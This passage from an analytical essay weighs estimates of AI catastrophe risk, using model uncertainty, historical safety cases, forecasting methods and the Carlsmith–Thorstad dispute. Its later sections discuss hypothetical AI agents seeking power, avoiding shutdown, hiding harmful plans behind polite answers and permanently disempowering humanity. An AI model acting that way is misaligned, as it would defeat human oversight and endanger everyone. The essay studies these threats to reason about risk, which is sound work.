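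Worried people also make first-layer arguments. One reply to "the experts are frightened" is Ball's doubts about their expertise, and a reply to "an AI has already escaped" is Mitchell's account of the safeguards.

### The burden of proof

Each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Marcus wants an account of how AI would annihilate us before he takes the prospect seriously, and some people who are worried about AI want proof that it is safe before anyone builds more of it. Kelly reads Moore as doing the same when he left the sceptic to produce a convincing argument. That was reasonable, because nearly everyone already had excellent grounds for believing they had hands. It is harder to say who should bear the burden of proof when informed people start from such different views.

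A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits if the prosecution fails to prove its case, and a drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market if the maker fails to prove that it is safe. These decisions don't show that the defendant is innocent or that the drug is dangerous. Similarly, if nobody can prove that AI will or won't kill us, a person's credence still depends on evidence that falls short of proof. Someone who claims a 10% chance of catastrophe hasn't claimed that it will happen, so objecting that they haven't proved it will doesn't rebut their claim.

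An argument that leaves out a step is hard to judge by any standard. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the 1,943 conclusions in their material depended on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, and the two sides disagree about extinction mainly over causes and forecasts. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises behind them than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47, but that may mean only that the pessimists felt they had more to explain.

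Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptics' case against worrying about extinction from AI, although the case is common in newspapers and interviews. This gap is a reason for sceptics to write more, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, because a person who thinks a subject is silly has little reason to spend years publishing on it.

### Explaining away the other side

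It is easier to guess at the motives of people who warn of an AI catastrophe than to answer their arguments. In 2023, Marcus asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on AI at all. The question was fair, but it could be taken as doubting their sincerity. By 2026 he accepted that many of them are sincere and have found ways to justify continuing. He still holds that their warnings have made the leading companies richer, with investors putting in billions more each time. Ball raises the possibility that talk of extinction works as salesmanship, even when the speaker is sincere. If these claims are true, they are good reasons to criticise the people involved, but the warnings could still be correct.

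People who worry about AI catastrophe can also point to motives behind the other side's view, and Gowers has given them an example. He admits that part of him resisted thinking about AI risk because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, and he carried on eating meat.

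Gowers's admission is evidence that intelligent people sometimes avoid the subject for reasons unrelated to its merits. It would be unfair to use it against other sceptics, who may have thought about AI for years. It also doesn't refute the objection Gowers used to make, because his reasons for raising it have no bearing on whether an AI has to want things in order to be dangerous. Motives matter when someone asks to be believed on their word, as Coxon and Hubinger partly did. Once a speaker has set out premises that other people can check, their motives are only a reason to check those premises carefully.

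## How low a probability a dismissal can justify

People who say an AI catastrophe won't happen seldom say how sure they are. Someone who is 99% sure and someone who is 99.9999% sure might both say it, but if they started from the same prior, the second person needs evidence about 10,000 times as strong as the first.

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million is also claiming to be extremely reliable. If they made one prediction a day with that much confidence, and the confidence was justified, they would be wrong about once every 2,700 years. People can be this reliable about some things, such as whether a particular lottery ticket will win, but the person needs a reason to think they can be this reliable about AI.

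### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low probabilities usually come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how this affects such estimates. Suppose a report calculates that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and nobody can be certain that it is. The chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is mistaken is called model uncertainty.

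Write X for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound. If the disaster happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability splits into two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is P(X | A) × P(A), and the other part splits in the same way. So:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A). Readers have to supply the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand:

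| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Risk added by a possible flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in ten million | 1 in ten billion | about 1.1 in a billion |

The middle row is Ord and colleagues' own example. In the first row, the total is 10,000 times the report's calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In the last row, the total barely differs from the calculated figure.

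So model uncertainty doesn't set an automatic floor under probabilities. People who say that nobody can be 99.9999% sure of anything are assuming something like the first row. A lottery shows how the last row can be right. Suppose we calculate that a stranger's ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, but the argument for that figure fails because somebody has rigged the draw. The stranger's ticket is no more likely than any other to be the one the cheat picked, so its chance is still about one in ten million. Ord and colleagues accept that lotteries would be impossible to run if we couldn't get such small probabilities right.

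The dispute therefore shifts to what credence in catastrophe someone should have if the argument fails. One way to estimate this is to imagine learning that the argument contains a serious mistake, but not what the mistake is. A sceptic might put AI catastrophe at one in a million because they think present methods can't produce superintelligence, and give that argument a 5% chance of being wrong. If they would put catastrophe at 2% on learning that superintelligence was coming, their overall credence should be about 0.1%, a thousand times their original estimate. To keep it as low as two in a million, they would have to put catastrophe at 1 in 50,000 even after learning that. They may have reasons to, such as Yann LeCun's view that countermeasures always follow new technologies, but then their low estimate depends mostly on those reasons, which need their own defence.

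Allowing one chance in a thousand that an argument is wrong is modest. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but by one estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many badly wrong papers are never retracted. An argument can rest on a faulty theory, as Lord Kelvin's did when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. It can also use the wrong model to apply a theory to the case, or contain a calculation error. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Arguments about what goals future machines will have are presumably less dependable than any of these, since they have neither an established theory nor a calculation to check.

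If an estimate of the risk is one in a billion, allowing for a possible mistake will almost always raise it, because nearly any other number a reader might fall back on is higher. A middling estimate could just as well fall as rise, and an estimate near 100% will almost always fall. Suppose someone thinks an argument for doom is conclusive if sound, but gives it a 10% chance of being flawed and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it were. They should put doom at 95% overall. To reach 99.9%, they would need to think the argument had only a one in 500 chance of being flawed.

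Ord and colleagues point out that the reasoning also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example should still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere alight. They calculated that the heated air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They compared two rates of energy flow and did not calculate a probability.

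The probability came later, from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. Three in a million was thus Compton's limit, but people have since repeated it as the calculated risk. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in a 1975 letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the physicist Hans Bethe wrote a rebuttal, according to the original version of the Discover article in Inside Science. An addendum to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

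Bethe had worked on the bomb for three years. He told Scientific American that it never occurred to him at the first test that the atmosphere might catch fire. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that it seemed "extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or the sea. Taken literally, his statement is about model uncertainty, because he gives a low probability to ignition being possible at all.

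The formula shows how hard Compton's limit was to meet. Suppose the calculation had shown ignition to be impossible, but had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If ignition had a 1% chance in that case, the total risk would be one in 100,000, more than three times his limit. To stay under the limit, he would have needed to put the chance of ignition below 0.3% even if the calculation was wrong.

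There was some reason to go that low, because a mistake in the calculation would have led to disaster only if it was in the dangerous direction and large enough to reverse the result. But large mistakes did happen in this work. The bomb designers at Los Alamos understood the physics and knew that lives depended on getting it right, yet in 1954 they predicted that a test called Castle Bravo would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

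### The colliders

The next such scare concerned machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might produce a clump of "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. In 1999 a team of physicists put the chance of producing a dangerous clump below two in a billion for each year of operation. They based their argument on cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars.

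The paper's argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. That makes "two in a billion" hard to accept as anyone's credence, even though an error wouldn't mean that the Earth was doomed. Different versions of the paper stated the risk differently, apparently because of typesetting mistakes.

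In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had taken the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the selection effect. They repaired the argument, and their new upper bound on the risk was below the old one, at less than one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a flaw in an argument on which everybody's life might have depended, but its conclusion held up. Bad arguments often have true conclusions, though people who stress model uncertainty sometimes write as if a flawed argument for safety were nearly as bad as danger.

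Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis in 2008 that concluded there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. No one could be that confident that the collider was safe, because even if the analysis had only one chance in a million of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would need to be below 10⁻³⁴.

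The written analysis is stronger than the spoken number because it has three layers. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in the Earth long ago. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail one time in a million. The failures aren't entirely unrelated, though, since the same people relied on much of the same physics throughout.

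Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report didn't settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that people would tolerate a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allowed at most about a 1.5 in ten million chance of destroying the Earth. If one in 10,000 arguments as good as the report's has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could answer that the cosmic-ray evidence is such an argument, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, often at higher energies, and this is reassuring under a wide range of theories.

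Sceptics about AI catastrophe have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, because nobody has observed many planets that built superintelligent machines and came to no harm. Sceptics can argue, for example, that killing everyone is difficult and that people can respond to trouble. But these are judgements about a situation that hasn't occurred, and it is hard to see how they could support a probability as low as the one that observations of neutron stars can support.

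### How likely are you to change your mind?

A low credence also limits how likely a person can think it is that their credence will later rise sharply. If someone's credences obey the laws of probability and they give AI catastrophe a 1% chance today, they must think there is at most a 10% chance that their credence will ever reach 10%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who came to think his own 5% estimate was too low, has used this limit to question both dismissive people and himself.

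The reason is easiest to see with 1,000 possible futures that seem equally likely now. The person's credence of 1% means they think 10 of these futures contain a catastrophe. New evidence sorts the futures into groups, and the person's credence in each group is the share of its futures that end in catastrophe. A group with a credence of 10% has one catastrophe for every ten futures. Since there are only 10 catastrophes, such groups can hold at most 100 futures, or 10% of the total. They can hold that many only if they contain all the catastrophes, which leaves a credence of zero in every other group. The same limit applies to the futures in which the credence ever reaches 10%, if we put each one into its group at the first moment that happens.

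The chance that a person's credence will ever grow to n times its present size is at most 1 in n. This is because today's credence has to equal the average of the credences the person might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If growth to n times were more likely than 1 in n, that average would be higher than today's credence.

This makes it possible to test a dismissal without settling any question about AI. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million can ask how likely it is that, within ten years, experiments, accidents or changes of mind among respected colleagues will raise their estimate to 1%. If their answer is more than 1 in 10,000, one in a million was too low. Someone who says they will take the risk seriously once it appears in a leading scientific journal should already be adjusting their estimate for the chance that it will.

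The same arithmetic applies to confident pessimists. A person who is 99% sure of doom gives survival a 1% chance, so they must think it at most 10% likely that they will ever see enough good news to lower their estimate to 90%. Someone who is 99.99% sure must think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. Given how often people in this debate revise their numbers, few on either side can justify being so sure that their own estimates won't change this much.

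The limit allows changes that a person can see coming. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall is deadly if there is one. Your credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so a mile before the spot. You should expect to see no sign and to raise your credence to 10%, although you also expect to survive. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely and will probably be safe can similarly expect to become a little more worried as it approaches. But a jump from 8% to 50% would need another explanation.

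Real people also change their minds without new evidence, when they notice that they had been wrong. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% soon after publishing it, which by this rule he should have considered less than 50% likely. He thinks it is better to say "oops" than to keep a new estimate low for consistency with an old one. He also warns against reading too much into extreme numbers. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, and a second later one in 10⁴⁰. That raises their credence by a factor of ten billion, but it gives no reason for more concern, because the first number was never a considered credence. Some very small probabilities given for AI catastrophe may not be the results of careful thought either.

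### What extreme confidence costs

The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes overconfident forecasts. The penalty is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 10, the penalty is 2 points if an event happens after a forecast of 1%, 6 points after a forecast of one in a million, and infinite after a forecast of zero. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the credences they really have.

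Imagine three forecasters who each judge the same 1,000 strange-sounding events and give every one of them the same probability:

| Probability given to each event | Penalty if none happens | Penalty if one happens | Penalty if five happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| One in a million | 0.0004 | 6.0 | 30.0 |

If nothing happens, the most dismissive forecaster scores best, but only 0.4 points more than the one who said 0.1%. Most of the benefit of scepticism therefore comes from going down to 0.1%. If a single surprise occurs, the most dismissive forecaster ends up well behind the one who said 0.1%.

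The most cautious forecaster, who gives everything a 1% chance, is penalized too, losing 4.4 points even if nothing happens. If one event in a thousand happens, that forecaster still does slightly worse than the one who said one in a million. Someone choosing between only those two numbers should choose the smaller one if they think the true frequency is below about 1 in 900. So the rule doesn't support the habit of saying 1% about anything one can't rule out. But it does mean that someone unsure whether 1 in 1,000 or one in a million is right should stay much closer to 1 in 1,000.

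### The case for very small numbers

That habit of never going below 1% has critics. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that in large systems probabilities tend towards 0 or 1, so a very low one is not odd. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay adds that past industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns before anything like superintelligence appeared.

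The coin example shows how small probabilities arise and how they mislead. The chance of 40 heads is one in a trillion only if the tosses are fair and independent. If there is one chance in a thousand that all 40 coins are double-headed, the chance of 40 heads is about one in a thousand. Similarly, a long chain of obstacles protects us only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The essay's other mathematical example is about large random networks. These almost never contain a route that visits every point once if their links are sparse, and almost always contain one if the links are dense enough. This shows that probabilities can be extreme, but someone who doesn't know how dense the links are can't tell which extreme applies.

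A reader of the essay replied that they had reached their own low but not tiny estimate by adding up several specific ways things could go wrong, such as a system trained towards the wrong goal or a person building a destructive one on purpose. They said the estimate didn't come from a general reluctance to say zero. But they then wondered whether they had given each scenario its small probability on the merits or only out of that same reluctance, which seems the right question.

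David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written widely against the case for AI risk, offers a more general defence of assigning very low probabilities. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, observes that one could make countless strong claims about the distant future. Most of them exclude each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. His example is the "time of carols", in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give it less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. In his view, such claims should get a trivial probability by default, and anyone who assigns a higher one has to argue for it.

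This is hard to dispute as a point about specific claims. Thorstad mainly targets the very specific claim that the danger to humanity is 10% to 20% this century, will soon fall by a factor of at least 10,000, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that carol scenarios aren't remotely as credible as this claim, and that he had been explaining how expected value works, with numbers only for illustration. Both could be right, since a claim can be far more credible than the carols and still be very improbable.

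How low a default probability AI catastrophe deserves depends on how specific the scenario is. A detailed story deserves a tiny probability, but "AI kills a large share of humanity this century" covers every route to that result. To estimate its probability by counting possible futures, someone has to say how many of them it includes, and people can get the answer they want by dividing the future more finely or more coarsely.

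The extinction rate of other species is a less arbitrary starting point. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction in any given century. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural rate is probably lower. Anyone who gives human extinction a 10% chance this century is claiming that AI has raised the risk to at least a thousand times the natural rate, which requires strong evidence.

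But the risk of extinction isn't constant. The dodo's long survival on Mauritius would have been a poor guide to its prospects once sailors had landed there. Another reader of the essay on scaled systems made a similar point, saying that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other hominids and exterminated them all, and asking why that isn't evidence. Researchers disagree about how much our ancestors were to blame, but they do know that several human species existed 100,000 years ago and only one does now. The base rate is less useful to someone who thinks AI is like the arrival of the sailors than to someone who thinks it is another tool, because the rate is drawn from the time before AI arrived.

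### One chance in five million

Carlsmith's 2021 report breaks the risk of an AI catastrophe into six claims. In his review of it, Thorstad gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. He gave 75% to powerful AI agents being feasible by 2070, 20% to strong incentives to build them, and only 0.1% to it being much harder to build agents with the right aims than superficially attractive ones with the wrong aims. He gave 30% to some of the agents with the wrong aims seeking power in harmful ways, 0.5% to this growing into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and 98% to that being an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Multiplying these probabilities puts the risk at about 0.00002%.

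That is one in five million, but the conversion is easy to get wrong. In an online discussion of the number, one person converted it to one in five hundred thousand, and another wrongly corrected that to one in fifty million. Errors by a factor of ten are hard to notice at this scale because people have little feel for the difference.

The estimate is low almost entirely because of two of its six numbers, 0.1% and 0.5%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains his doubts about the ideas behind them. Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent with almost any goal will seek power. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals but denies that machines will therefore seek it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case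 for danger holds only if machines want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad also thinks that writers on the subject move too quickly from small faults to enormous ones. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong aims, but it wouldn't be a threat. Known cases in which training produced the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests but hoarded keys instead. Language models understand instructions much better than such systems do. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

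This exchange shows that the model could give the right answer. It is weaker evidence about what a dangerous system would do, because a capable system with bad aims would also give the right answer. Thorstad allows this when he notes that such a system would be unlikely to announce its plans. By the likelihood-ratio test, a polite refusal is weak evidence that a system is safe unless dangerous systems would be noticeably less likely to give one.

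Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines will seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows in a simple model that most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that counting possible values doesn't show which ones a machine is likely to have. He himself, for example, could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reassigning his values among those outcomes would make him a criminal, but he isn't one, largely because of his upbringing. Training might similarly give a machine values that don't lead it to seek power.

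Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what a machine will do, because we can't always rank the machine's options by how much power they bring. The claim is more helpful for predicting agents that have a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. Carlsmith likewise replies that whether an agent seeks power depends on how easily it could succeed. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to work, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He concedes that instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his report. He also concedes that there is no clean argument for expecting machines to try to take over if they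 couldn't do so easily, only a list of difficulties that becomes more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

If Thorstad is right, the leading arguments don't establish that machines will seek catastrophic amounts of power. But that doesn't show that there is only a 0.1% chance that giving them the right aims is that hard. He can get to that figure with his rule that strong claims start out with trivial probabilities, but he and Carlsmith disagree about whether this is a strong claim or an ordinary worry about a new kind of agent.

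Model uncertainty matters a great deal to a product of probabilities like this one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Thorstad has misunderstood how such machines work, and that in that case both of his smallest numbers should be 50%. With his other four numbers unchanged, the total rises to about 1 in 9,000, more than 500 times his estimate. If each of the two numbers instead had its own independent 1% chance of needing that correction, the total would be only about 1 in 380,000. A single misunderstanding behind both is quite plausible, because both depend on what such machines would want and how capable they would be.

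Carlsmith's limit implies that a person whose credence is one in five million must also think they have at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Thorstad might not accept that this applies to him. He has since called his figure too generous, but he has also said he isn't convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. If he doesn't regard the figure as his credence, the limit doesn't apply to him, but then other people can't cite the figure as a reason to be 99.99998% sure that there will be no catastrophe.

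## How to assign a rough probability

Someone who trusts neither Evan Hubinger's 10% nor David Thorstad's one in five million can make their own estimate. The usual methods replace the question of whether an AI catastrophe will happen with smaller questions that may be easier to answer. Each method first requires a definition of "catastrophe" and a date by which it would have to happen.

### Reference classes

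A reference class is a set of past cases in which the frequency of an event serves as a starting estimate of its probability in a new case. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of a car insurer, who can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. The method works well when there are many past cases and the new one resembles them.

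An unusual event can fit several classes. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a Greek exit looked unique. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could count as a failed negotiation, as a state withdrawing from an international agreement or as a forced change of currency. Each class has its own frequency, and forecasters can't tell from the records which one to use.

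Estimates of the risk from AI also depend on which past cases are counted. The extinction rate of mammal species suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, but the fate of the other human species suggests a much higher one. Another estimate might use inventions that people feared would destroy the world, none of which has. After n inventions without a catastrophe, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) that the next one will cause one. That is about 8% for a list of ten inventions and about 1% for a list of a hundred. The length of the list depends on choices such as whether to count every kind of bomb separately.

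Trying several reference classes at least shows a person how much their estimate depends on which one they choose. People who quote only one have usually chosen it because they already had a view of what AI is like.

### Splitting the scenario into steps

If no past case is similar enough, a person can divide the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* with the six claims whose probabilities Thorstad later also estimated.

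| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI agents that make plans, understand their situation and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
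| Some agents do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimates the chance of a permanent loss of control, which need not kill a large share of humanity. Someone estimating the chance of mass death would also have to estimate how likely a loss of control is to cause it.

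The method is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and two claims account for a factor of 32,000. On the claim that safe agents would be difficult to build, Thorstad gave 0.1% and Carlsmith 40%. On the claim that the damage would grow into a takeover, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Carlsmith again gave 40%. Carlsmith had doubts about both claims. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before anyone used the systems, and he noted that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human power. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers, chosen before he looked at Carlsmith's, gave 3%, which he then raised to about 4%.

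Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the answer artificially low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single claim a very high probability. If someone never goes above 90%, six steps can't give a total above 53%, and splitting each step in two lowers that ceiling to 28% even though nothing about the world has changed. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone estimating the fifth claim should picture a world in which AI agents have already done $1 trillion of damage, but may picture the present one instead. Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the claims is false, for example if researchers build dangerous agents out of curiosity when there is little money in it.

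Carlsmith discussed all three problems. He replied that an argument with very few steps can have the opposite fault, because it obscures how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many. He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his six claims. He also reworked the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this is a weak check, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep the numbers consistent.

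The bias can also run the other way. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (the review's title)

 objects that Carlsmith's framing asks what it would take to cause a catastrophe, when he could have asked what it would take to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety also takes six steps, a person who never goes above 90% for a step will put the chance of safety at 53% or less, and so the risk at 47% or more. Working in both directions and comparing the answers is a good way to find out how much of an estimate comes from this habit.

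Carlsmith's figure was also unstable. Low and high values for the six steps gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

### Estimates for different scenarios

People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can set that question aside by estimating the risk separately for each speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such estimates from Wave 9 of the institute's expert panel survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

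| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single figure, a person multiplies the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario and adds the results:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid)

If rapid progress has a 50% chance, the risk by 2100 is half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. If it has an 80% chance, the risk is 8.4%. The panel's record of underestimating AI is a reason to favor the higher figure.

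Progress could also fall in between, but the institute gave no figure for a middle scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's earlier results, reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the middle. If the risk there is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%. A commenter on the post argues that it misreports the answers to this question, so these weights are doubtful. But whatever the weights, anyone who accepts the panel's two risk figures and thinks the middle scenario's risk falls between them should put the overall risk between 2% and 10%.

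The difference between the scenarios doesn't show how much risk people would avoid by slowing AI down. In an example from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more Covid deaths if a government makes masks compulsory, because governments tend to bring in such rules when many people are dying. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how fiercely countries compete.

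Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but calls "probability of doom" a misleading concept, because people's choices could make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with people at AI companies who talked about the number as though their own decisions didn't affect it. One remedy is to estimate the risk separately for each choice. If the risk is 10% without a policy and 8% with it, the policy lowers the risk by two percentage points, and that difference is more useful to know than either figure alone.

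*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) extends the method to conditional trees. A tree starts with a question that will have an answer within a few years and branches into questions about later years. In the paper's invented example, forecasters first say whether AI will pass a demanding programming test by 2030, then whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. At the ends of the branches, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. As answers come in, people can see which branch they are on.

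The opening question has to be relevant. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series will also have a definite answer, but that answer gives no information about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore score a question by taking the difference between the average forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no", and dividing it by how much forecasters still disagree once they know the answer. If the average forecast is 20% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", and the typical spread after each answer is 5 percentage points, the score is 3, whereas the Red Sox question scores close to zero.

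### Comparison with known odds

A person who has only a vague sense that a catastrophe is "unlikely" can compare it with events whose odds are known. They might ask whether it is more or less likely than a fair coin landing heads several times in a row:

| Heads in a row | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about one in a million |

Someone who finds a catastrophe less likely than flipping three heads in a row but more likely than flipping seven puts its probability between 0.8% and 12.5%. Bets, a common way to make such comparisons for other events, work badly here because nobody could use the winnings from a correct bet on the end of the world.

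Comparing a probability with more familiar ones can show that the speaker has misjudged how large it is. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her estimate of a 15% chance of AI catastrophe as a sign that she was an optimist about technology. That is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and few people would call a plane safe if it had a 15% chance of crashing.

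Asteroid impacts are a useful comparison because they can cause harm on the right scale. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, scientists can also use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. So someone who says AI is less dangerous than asteroids is committing to a fairly definite and very low probability.

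Comparisons only put a number on what a person already believes, without adding information about AI. Below about 1%, that belief may be too unsteady to measure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. They suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where people can practise estimating probabilities below 1% and see how accurate they were.

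### Combining different people's estimates

Suppose one well-informed person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.001%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is about 5%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99,999, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 949, or a probability of about 0.1%. This is nearly fifty times lower than the arithmetic mean.

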